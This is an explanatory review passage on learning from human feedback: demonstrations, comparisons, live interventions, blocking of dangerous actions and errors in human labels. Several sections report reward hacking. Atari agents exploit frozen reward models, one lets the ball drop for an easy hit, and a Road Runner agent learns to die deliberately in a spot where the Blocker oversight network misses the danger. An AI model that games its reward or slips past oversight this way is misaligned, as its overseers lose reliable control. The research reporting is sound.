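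## Are comparisons cheaper than demonstrations?

Comparisons take less skill and physical effort than demonstrations, but they don't always take less time. Anyone who recognises a good backflip can judge which of two clips shows a better one, while a demonstrator has to perform the task, often with unfamiliar equipment. However, 20 minutes of demonstration can teach an agent something that thousands of comparisons would not. In a 2018 experiment on Atari games, adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

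### Copying actions or inferring a reward

In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. The agent needs no reward or trial and error, but it has little information about how to act in situations the person never reached. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a car that has learned to merge from a few demonstrations. When it meets a driver more aggressive than any in the recordings, it keeps following the examples and causes an accident. Someone who takes the wheel at such moments can show the car what to do.

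Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain the person's choices. A common model assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate a run $\tau$ if its total reward $R(\tau)$ is high:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

The sum covers every run $\tau'$ that the person could have produced, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose good ones. With only two possible runs and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, so a demonstration is like a comparison in which the person picks one run out of all the possible ones. A robot arm can move in too many ways to list, so many methods estimate the sum from a sample. The agent then trains on the inferred reward, and may learn to earn more of it than the person did.

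### What a demonstrator needs

A person can demonstrate a task to a robot arm by guiding it by hand or by steering it with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or hand gestures. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) notes that researchers often consider hand guidance the most natural method. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), twelve students practised each method until they felt confident, then gave five successful demonstrations. They needed less practice with hand guidance than with virtual reality or a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for three-dimensional movement (p = 0.038). All studied computer science or engineering, and half called themselves experts in training robots, so other people might need more practice with every method. Hand guidance also requires a physical robot that is safe to stand beside.

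The demonstrator's skill at a task limits what an agent can learn by copying, but when a person judges the agent's behaviour instead, their own skill limits it less, if at all. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of the early system in which people pressed keys for approval and disapproval. The agent performed the task better than the people who had trained it.

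Even skilled people may demonstrate something other than what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. A car that copied them perfectly would drive too boldly for their taste.

Demonstrators also can't attend to everything at once. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*, twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. They had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. If the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations, the robot can't infer whether the demonstrator didn't care about that distance or was busy keeping the mug level.

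More demonstrations didn't reliably solve this. When the robot simply asked for more, or first showed what it had learned, the runs chosen with the new reward got worse by about 2% of the possible range. They improved by about 2% when the robot named the aim it was unsure about, but only if the system also gave that aim extra weight when learning from the new demonstrations. People also interpreted this request differently. When told that the robot was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some moved the mug closer to show a safe working distance, and others kept it as far away as possible.

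### How much information each gives

A comparison gives at most one bit of information. Ibarz and colleagues, who ran the 2018 Atari experiment, assume 750 labels per hour and estimate that people provide only a few hundred bits in that time. An Atari demonstrator chooses one of 18 actions about 15 times per second. Each choice can carry up to 4.2 bits, for a maximum of about 225,000 bits per hour, or 300 times the maximum for comparisons. The real figure is much lower because most actions are predictable from the previous ones, and many of the remaining bits describe small joystick movements that have nothing to do with the goal.

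A demonstration also reveals little about how bad the alternatives are. Suppose a robot can carry coffee along three routes. One stays well clear of the laptop and has a total reward of 3, one passes close to it and has a total of 1, and one goes directly over it and has a total of −2. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the person demonstrates the route that stays clear. Swapping the totals of the other two routes would not change this probability, so the demonstration provides no information about which of them is worse.

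One comparison between the two routes would probably settle which is better. The person would choose the close pass with probability 0.953 if it is the better route and 0.047 if it is the worse one. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the answer provides 0.72 bits of information about which route is better. This information becomes useful once something blocks the route the person demonstrated.

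### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons on nine Atari games. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. The agent first learned to copy these recordings and kept them in its replay buffer throughout training. It then learned from preference labels on 1.7-second clips of its own play. The researchers tried 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, which would take a person from about one and a half hours for the fewest to about nine hours for the most.

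Most of the labels came from a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. One version also paired the agent's earliest clips with random clips from the tester's demonstrations and marked the tester's as better, which added up to 1,000 labels without using anyone's time. The table shows results with 6,800 scripted labels, and the last column includes these extra labels.

| Game | Length of demonstrations | Tester's average score | Agent with labels only | Agent with labels and demonstrations |
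|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, demonstrations led the agent to places it never found by exploring at random. In *Qbert*, the agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels alone. At 750 labels per hour, the demonstrations and labels together took just under three hours of human time, compared with nine for labels alone. These times exclude however long the tester had spent getting good at the games. The first demonstration also seems to help far more than the fifth. Using 20% of the recordings, typically one episode, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as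 well as using all of them.

In *Enduro*, the tester drove poorly, and the demonstrations held the agent back. The automatic labels caused a similar problem in *Breakout*. The tester never used the trick of sending the ball behind the wall, so the labels favoured mediocre play.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for demonstrations combined with preference labels to beat copying the demonstrations alone in seven of the nine games. One exception was *Private Eye*, where preference labels seriously hurt performance unless the system added the automatic labels.

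The experiment also supports labelling recent behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents exploited loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. During ordinary training, the labeller could mark such behaviour down once it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting reward hacking. Demonstrations had helped with exploration in all three games but hadn't made the reward model safe to use without further labels.

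Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled clips in a separate set of runs. In most games their labels worked about as well as the program's, but some also led to odd behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the labeller penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart.

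### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, corrected versions of a clip, scores for typical combinations of situation and action (called descriptions in the paper), and comparisons between two such combinations. A program provided 10,000 examples of each in ten simulated environments, most of them walking or driving tasks. The demonstrations came from agents already trained on the true reward, and the reward model was trained to score them above random behaviour.

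Descriptions and comparisons between them were generally the best kinds of feedback, but demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Demonstrations produced less accurate rewards than most other kinds of feedback, yet a simulated humanoid trained on those rewards performed almost as well as the expert agent. When the researchers added errors, the rewards learned from comparisons and ratings lost more accuracy than those learned from demonstrations, which had started out less accurate.

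Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback on the running cheetah, but on the two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

This is good evidence that comparisons aren't uniquely informative, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback takes the least human time. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours. At about 16 seconds each, roughly what people needed to guide the arm with the mug, 10,000 demonstrations would take 44 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot. The simulated expert also started from whatever position the learner had reached, sometimes in the middle of a fall. A person would find it very hard to take control of a simulated cheetah mid-fall and keep it running.

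### Effort ratings from two groups of twelve

*Asking Smarter Questions* examines more directly how tiring each kind of teaching is. It uses the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a 1988 questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Each rating here runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a heavier load, and the overall workload is the unweighted average of the six.

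One group was the twelve people who answered the on-screen queries described earlier, and the other was the twelve who had guided a real arm in the study by Merker and colleagues. In both cases, the robot had named the aim it was uncertain about.

| Average rating | Preference queries | Hand-guided demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
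| Overall workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The difference in physical demand is large, as expected, because one group clicked buttons and the other pushed a robot arm. It accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload, and the rest could easily be due to chance.

Comparing separate groups is weak evidence in any case. People use such scales differently, so one person may give the same work a 20 and another a 40. If the same people had tried both methods, these differences would largely have cancelled out. The demonstrators were also older on average (28.5 against 23.8), and they rated the work after six demonstrations, while the other group did so after 20 queries. Nobody measured whether six demonstrations taught the robot as much as 20 answers.

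The advantage in overall workload may also depend on the robot explaining what to look for. Without that explanation, people rated the queries at about 25 overall, slightly above the 24.2 for demonstrations. A badly explained query can apparently be about as demanding as moving the arm, although much less of the demand is physical.

### When a demonstration is the better use of time

The case for demonstrations is strongest when the agent rarely succeeds, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent can explore for novelty before the first query without taking any human time, but it may still not find what a demonstrator could show in minutes.

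Long tasks also favour demonstrations. If setting a table takes a minute, watching two attempts side by side takes a minute and gives one bit of information, while demonstrating the task takes about as long and shows every step in the right order. Short clips would make comparisons faster, but they don't suit tasks with several stages.

When a task is easy for a person, demonstrating it can take about as long as answering a few comparison queries. Guiding a robot arm across a table takes 16 seconds, which is as long as three to five answers about short clips and less than the 27 seconds people needed per query in the study of robot signals mentioned earlier. Almost nobody could demonstrate a harder task such as Hopper's backflip.

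### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Someone who can demonstrate the task even roughly can use both demonstrations and comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues use a few demonstrations to narrow down what the person might want, then use comparisons to settle the details. They prove that this order is the most efficient for their model. The content of a demonstration doesn't depend on what the robot has already learned, so giving it early loses nothing. The robot chooses its comparison questions using what it has learned, so it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstrations.

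Their system also stops asking questions when the expected benefit of the next one falls below its cost, such as the time it takes to answer. In simulations and two user studies with a physical robot arm, the combination learned the reward more efficiently than the alternatives. However, like CRED, the method only has to learn the weights of known features, which takes much less data than training a reward network.

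Bad demonstrations can also make the queries that follow less useful. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still moved the knife too close to it after ten queries, which a program apparently answered. A version that discarded the demonstrations' evidence about the cat before asking the queries kept the knife far enough away.

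Another risk is that the reward model forgets the demonstrations when it moves on to preferences, as may have happened with the button-pressing arm of Cao and colleagues. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the switch by training on both throughout. Their method, LEOPARD, treats each demonstration as better than every run the agent has produced so far. If the demonstration has a total of 2 and the agent's three runs have totals of 1, 0 and 0, the model gives the demonstration a probability of

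$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0+e^0} = 0.61$$

and training raises this figure. The sum covers only runs that exist, so nobody has to estimate it over all possible ones. The method can use failed demonstrations too, by ranking them below the agent's runs, so a person's botched attempts aren't wasted.

With scripted feedback and 16 runs per setting, LEOPARD did better than training on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. Mixing kinds of feedback was often better than using only one. But the method assumes that good demonstrations will always be better than anything the agent does. With a demonstrator like the *Enduro* tester, this would eventually lower the scores of driving better than the tester's, so someone would have to notice and remove the demonstrations.

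## What does it cost to step in and correct the agent?

To step in, a person has to watch the agent for as long as it runs, even though they control it for only part of that time. In a 2025 driving test, people controlled a simulated car for 29% of a 12-minute training session and watched for the rest. On real robot arms, training with interventions takes from a few minutes to six hours. The person has to react quickly and usually must be able to steer the robot out of trouble. In return, they can prevent accidents that someone comparing clips would see only afterwards.

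### How human-gated training works

Demonstrations rarely show an agent how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger, an older method, addresses this by letting the half-trained agent act some of the time while an expert keeps supplying the right action. When the task is driving, a weighted random draw determines at every step whether the car follows the expert or the agent. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer badly under this arrangement because the car responds to only some of their movements, which feels like a lag in the controls.

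In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the person decides when the agent drives. The agent first learns to copy demonstrations, which consisted of 10,000 recorded actions in the experiment. It then drives while the person watches. When the car seems to be getting into danger, the person takes over by turning the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. The system stores only the person's actions during these recoveries, adds them to the earlier data and retrains the policy, which then drives in the next round. The experiment had five such rounds of about 2,000 actions each, although the last needed fewer because the agent rarely got into danger by then.

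Like fresh preference labels, these corrections address the current policy's behaviour. Once the agent has learned to stay on the road, the person no longer has to correct that and can concentrate on, say, how closely it passes other cars. A correction also includes a better action, which the agent can copy without a reward model.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or copying demonstrations alone. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, its policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The road test used only five obstacle layouts, so Kelly and colleagues treat it as no more than a promising sign.

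The road test also took two people. One could see the simulated obstacles and had a second steering wheel, and the other was a safety driver who monitored the car throughout. A count of corrective actions leaves out all of the safety driver's time and much of the other person's.

### One takeover, several preferences

An agent that makes a mistake will probably repeat it a moment later, and under HG-DAgger the person has to correct it again. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to get more from each takeover. About once a second, their system predicts where a simulated car will go over the next ten steps if the agent repeats its current action. It draws this path on the screen as dots, which turn red if the path leads to a crash, so the person doesn't have to guess what the agent will do and can take over with a gamepad before the car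 is in danger.

Suppose the car is heading for a parked van. The agent would drive straight on, but the person steers left. The system predicts where the car would have been after one, two, three and four more steps of driving straight. It assumes the person would have preferred steering left in each of those places too. Together with the place where the person took over, this gives five preferences from one human-controlled step.

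Write $a^+$ for the person's action, $a^-$ for the agent's and $\tilde s$ for the real or predicted situation. The policy trains on each preference with the loss

$$-\ln\text{logistic}\left(\beta\ln\pi(a^+|\tilde s) - \beta\ln\pi(a^-|\tilde s)\right)$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1. This resembles contrastive preference learning, but it compares single actions instead of clips. The agent also copies the person's actual driving, and it seems to need both kinds of training. When a program stood in for the person, the success rate was 81% with both, 42% with copying alone and 4% with preferences alone.

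The number of future steps, $L$, involves a trade-off. Cai and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the agent's shortfall in total reward compared with the person is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error that remains after training on the preferences. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the situations in the preference data differ from those the agent visits, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the recorded actions differ from what the person and the agent would do there. A larger $L$ reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ because it covers more of the situations the agent would reach. But it also increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, because a gentle turn that clears the van from 20 metres away may not clear it from five. In the driving task, four future steps (about 0.4 seconds) worked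 best.

Five students with driving licences and gaming experience took part in the human experiments. They first practised until they completed ten successful runs in a row. The table shows how well the trained agents drove without human help on roads they hadn't trained on. PVP is an earlier method that teaches the agent to value the person's actions above its own.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | All training steps | Success rate |
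|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Copying demonstrations | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |

The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. The 0% success rate from copying them looks suspicious, but inconsistent human driving can't be the whole explanation, because copying 20,000 steps of a program's driving gave only 12%.

The number of human-controlled steps understates the time the person spent, because they had to watch all 10,000 steps. If every step took equally long, they spent about three and a half of the 12 minutes driving and eight and a half watching. Even with watching counted in full, interventions took less time than demonstrations, since 20,000 steps of driving would take about 24 minutes at the same pace. In 12 minutes, a person could answer roughly 140 to 240 questions about short clips. The experiment didn't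 include clip comparisons, so it can't show which would have been the better use of the time.

All the tests took place in simulation, where the system can predict the car's path by running the simulator ahead. A simple physics model that treats all other traffic as stationary did almost as well in the tests with a program, succeeding 78% of the time. The method also assumes that the person's corrections are right, which is often not true.

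### Late corrections

If someone grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the agent learns to avoid trees at the last moment but not to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* tested the effect of intervention timing on a simulated humanoid, with a program making the corrections. With equal amounts of corrective data, HG-DAgger's average score was 4,165 with early interventions, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with late interventions.

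People also took over late without being told to, either because they didn't react in time or because they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the agent would recover. The researchers therefore asked them to rate each delay from 1 to 4. A 1 meant the agent had made only a minor mistake, a 2 that it was about to crash within ten steps or had slowed down badly, a 3 that only immediate action could save it, and a 4 that the takeover came too late.

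The system turns these ratings into preferences between clips. A clip that ended in an intervention counts as worse than one that didn't, but only if the person was at least as tolerant during the clip they interrupted as during the other. If an attentive person stopped one car after a slight wobble and a distracted person let another car swerve across two lanes, the intervention doesn't show that the wobble was worse. The system then uses the preferences to train a network to predict the cost of each action, using the Bradley-Terry formula with costs in place of rewards. The policy learns to copy the corrections and avoid actions with high predicted costs.

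The same study includes a rare comparison of this approach with ordinary clip preferences. Human experts supervised simulated cars in three traffic tasks. For the clip-preference version, they compared 2,200 pairs of clips for the highway, 800 for the roundabout and 1,000 for the intersection, to match the number of interventions. "Runs cut short" are those in which the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

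| Task and measure | HG-DAgger | With clip preferences | With delay ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highway, distance | 510 | 513 | 928 |
| Highway, runs cut short | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout, runs cut short | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Intersection, completed | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Intersection, runs cut short | 45% | 46% | 40% |

On the highway, adding clip preferences to the corrections helped very little, though giving 2,200 answers would take about two to three hours. Rating the delay of an intervention afterwards should take much less time.

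But this doesn't show that interventions are better than fresh preference labels. All three versions learned from interventions, so the experiment compared two kinds of additional information. The clips came from stored data, and the system picked pairs on which several policies disagreed, which may have made the pairs hard to judge. The version with delay ratings also learned from extra runs without a supervisor. Without that extra training, it still travelled 833 units on the highway, and half of its runs there were cut short.

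### When people step in

Much research on interventions replaces the person with a program that steps in whenever the agent's current action is bad enough. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested whether people intervene this way by recording eight of them as they supervised a simulated robot arm. Over 24 training runs, the value of the agent's current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that intervenes mostly when progress stalls. Six training methods ranked in the same order with this supervisor as with real people, while rankings with older kinds of simulated supervisor matched the human results less closely. However, the comparison covered only six methods, and the researchers had tuned the new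 supervisor on human data.

People's standards also depend on how good the robot is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a real arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for some people and 75% for others. People with the poor robot failed to correct 11.3% of the attempts that were going to fail, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. But they unnecessarily corrected only 2.0% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 9.8%.

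An agent therefore shouldn't treat every uncorrected action as approved, especially early in training when it performs badly. When the robot's movements were easy to follow, people also corrected the good robot sooner than the poor one. The study of delayed interventions assumed the opposite, that people become more relaxed as the agent improves. Both could be true, because nobody in the 60-person study saw a robot get better. Someone who has watched an agent improve for an hour may trust it more than someone who sees a good robot for the first time.

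The moments before a takeover may still contain useful information. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned 876 corrections of a real robot arm, from a study of 120 people, into two sets of preferences. One set is based on the assumption that the corrected path was better than the robot's planned path. The other is based on the assumption that the situation steadily worsened before the person stepped in, so each moment was better than the next. A value function learned from either set scores how good a situation seems to the person.

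Preferences from after the takeover were better for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Preferences from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18 seconds in the tests used to choose settings. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections weren't in the training data. These preferences take no extra human time because they come from corrections people make anyway. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used them to train a robot, so it isn't clear how many later corrections they would save.

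### Blocking dangerous actions

A person can also prevent accidents without showing the agent how to do the task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check every action an agent was about to take in three Atari games. If an action would lead to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked it, the system substituted a safe action, and the agent received a penalty. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and permanently replaced the person after about four and a half hours.

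The person needed no skill at the games, because the researchers chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. In *Pong*, for example, the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand. Agents that received penalties but no blocking still caused occasional catastrophes, and in *Pong* the researchers traced this to the agent forgetting how bad the catastrophes were.

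*Road Runner* was harder because the agent could score more points by dying on the first level and replaying part of it than by moving on. An early Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, and the Blocker did not detect the danger. Correcting mistakes in the labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. Reward models trained only on early labels have the same problem with behaviour the agent learns later.

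Saunders and colleagues also give a formula for the human time that this kind of training needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to check one action, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of actions a person must check to see one. In *Pong*, the total checking time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

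The time was this short only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Starting with an agent that had already learned this, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the researchers estimate at least a year. A reliable Blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer. The researchers suggest, among other things, having agents seek out dangerous actions while someone is there to block them.

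### Training real robots

Robot arms can't practise for 100 million steps, so researchers use human help to keep training short. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which most later studies use for comparison. A person first spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect examples of success and failure, which are used to train a network to recognise when the task is done. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Finally, the arm practises by reinforcement learning while the person supervises it with a SpaceMouse and takes over when it gets stuck or runs into trouble.

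The corrections go into both the store of demonstrations and the ordinary replay buffer. People intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the robot overestimate how well it will do from situations it reaches by itself.

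The robot arms reached 100% success at inserting a memory card after 1.5 hours of training and at fitting a timing belt after six hours. Policies that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded 29% of the time with the memory card and 2% with the timing belt. On most of the other tasks, the arms also reached 100% after between one and 2.5 hours. A person had to supervise throughout and, on some tasks, reset the objects by hand between attempts.

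*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports weaker results for HIL-SERL. Its success rate averaged 58.0% over five tasks after 80.7 minutes of training, with a person controlling 47.1% of the robot's steps. The researchers' own method, PACT, reached 82.5% in 63.0 minutes, with 32.3% of the steps under human control. That is roughly 20 minutes of steering, compared with 38 for HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, an assembly, PACT succeeded 62.5% of the time after 122 minutes of training, and HIL-SERL 10.0% after 140. The original 100% results may therefore depend on the tasks, the robot and the operator's skill at intervening.

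Easy tasks can take much less time. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot arm reached over 90% success on the easier of two peg-in-hole tasks within the first few minutes, but it needed human help for longer on the harder one. Methods of this kind often need demonstrations as well. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, starts each of its five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, and the effort of providing them has to be added to that of the interventions.

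The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study corrected the robot less well than they demonstrated the task, although many methods treat corrections as good examples to copy. They also sometimes used a different strategy from the one the agent eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections mainly to suggest actions for the agent to try. The agent gets a small bonus for each step under human control, which makes it more likely to explore similar actions, and it copies the corrections only weakly.

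If the bonus counted towards the agent's estimate of future reward at earlier steps, it would encourage the agent to get stuck, because a rescue and its bonus usually follow. Q-OIL avoids this by learning a separate estimate from the task reward alone and using it for everything after the current step. In simulation, a version without this separation performed worse as the bonus increased.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, all supervised by one person, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while the best competing method never succeeded. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% for the best competing method.

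Another way to save human time is to let a program intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains one to detect when the robot has been stuck for a while and guide it back to a better position. On five real tasks, this reduced human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL and raised the success rate by 8.6%. The saving in human time is smaller if someone still has to watch the robot. A later version, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also automates the decision to return control to the robot, but still lets a person take over for safety.

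### Interventions or clips?

Whether preference labels or interventions take less human time depends largely on how much experience the agent needs. Hopper's evaluator saw only about one per cent of its practice, while a supervisor would have had to watch all 70 hours. Supervising would probably have taken even longer than that, because simulations often run faster than a person can follow. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down for the human supervisor. When a robot arm learns to insert a peg within a few minutes, a person can easily watch all of its practice.

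Interventions also require more skill than comparisons, because a supervisor has to take control of a robot that is already in a bad position, often with a SpaceMouse. Most people may be unable to do this when the robot has a complex body. The study of delayed interventions used a program instead of a person to correct its simulated humanoid, because human experts found it too difficult to control. *ROVE* (2026), which presents a method for humanoid robots, assumes that interventions will vary in quality, and cites work in which a robot hand jumped when the person took over because its position didn't match theirs. Blocking needs less skill, but the agent then has to work out how to do the task for itself.

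Timing also matters much more for interventions than for preference labels. A person who takes ten seconds longer to compare two clips gives an equally useful answer, but a supervisor who is one second late may only be able to show the agent how to avoid a crash at the last moment. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever people can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical when teaching a robot arm to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, so they used 30 demonstrations instead. A person could still watch recordings of two attempts and say which was better.

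However, clip comparisons can't prevent the first accident, because someone has to see a clip of it before the reward model can learn that it was bad. A car on a public road needs someone ready to take over whether or not it learns from them, so most of the cost of watching has to be paid anyway, and recording what that person does adds little to it.

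## How reliable are the labels people give?

People's labels are usually good enough to train a simulated robot, but they contain more errors and disagreements than most experiments allow for. Most claims of feedback efficiency rest on scripted labellers, which compare clips using the benchmark's own reward and usually make no mistakes. When researchers repeat an experiment with real people, the agents often do about as well as with scripted labels and sometimes clearly worse. Some of the difference comes from mistakes, but people also care about things the benchmark doesn't reward, and sometimes a clip misleads them about what happened.

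### What a scripted labeller leaves out

The scripted labeller uses the same hidden reward that researchers use to grade the trained agent, so its labels are correct by definition in that test. A human labeller has to work out the goal from an instruction, watch two moving figures and decide how much posture matters compared with speed. They may look away, get bored or notice a fault that the benchmark's programmer never thought of.

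Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) write in *B-Pref* that testing each new method on real people takes too long, which is the usual reason for having programs give the labels instead. Three of the four researchers had just published PEBBLE, which they had tested mostly with perfect labels. In *B-Pref* they called such labels unrealistic and built a benchmark in which the program simulates human faults.

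### A program with human faults

The program prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\left[r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right]\right)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. The number $\beta$ sets how consistent the labeller is. At 0 the labeller guesses, and at very large values it always picks the clip with the higher total. If $\gamma$ is below 1, earlier steps count for less, as if the labeller mainly remembered the end of the clip.

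Lee and colleagues added one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect labeller. They tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on four tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Each result covers ten runs.

| Fault | What the program does | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Follows the formula with $\beta = 1$ | Often poor performance |
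| Slips | Reverses 10% of its answers | Often poor performance |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal if their totals are close | Little harm, and better than perfect labels on four legs |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are bad | Little harm, and better than perfect labels on four legs |
| Short-sightedness | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$ | Not among the faults they single out as harmful |

Labels that allow ties can beat perfect labels because a perfect labeller has to choose even when one clip is only slightly better, and training then exaggerates the difference. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs by the reward models' uncertainty produced more ties than choosing at random, yet the agent performed better. Pairs that look alike may therefore do less harm if the labeller can call them equal.

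The program called two clips a tie if their rewards differed by less than 10% of what the current policy earns in an average clip. If the agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip is worth 25 points on average, so two clips tie if they differ by less than 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues used the same rule on ten tasks and got ties on about 5% of pairs in one task and more than 95% in another. A person's ties are unlikely to follow this rule closely.

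With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. This should matter little for steady running, where the end of a clip looks much like the beginning, but it could matter more when an arm moves clumsily early on and then recovers.

An inconsistent labeller errs more often on close pairs. With $\beta = 1$, the labeller picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1 point and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Slips are as common on easy pairs as on close ones, and Cao and colleagues point out that no reward function can explain slips on easy pairs. In their button-pressing test, PEBBLE succeeded 72% of the time with an inconsistent labeller, while another preference method succeeded 16% of the time with 10% slips. The comparison is rough because the methods and training lengths differed, but it suggests that errors on close pairs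 do less harm.

The 2017 system allowed for mistakes by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Lee and colleagues tried this adjustment with PEBBLE on the walker, using 500 labels from a program that made mistakes at exactly that rate, and found only a marginal gain. Collecting more labels doesn't always help either. When Mu and colleagues used a labeller that guessed whenever two runs were about equally good, the SURF method scored 488 with 2,000 labels and 468 with 10,000.

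### How often people agree

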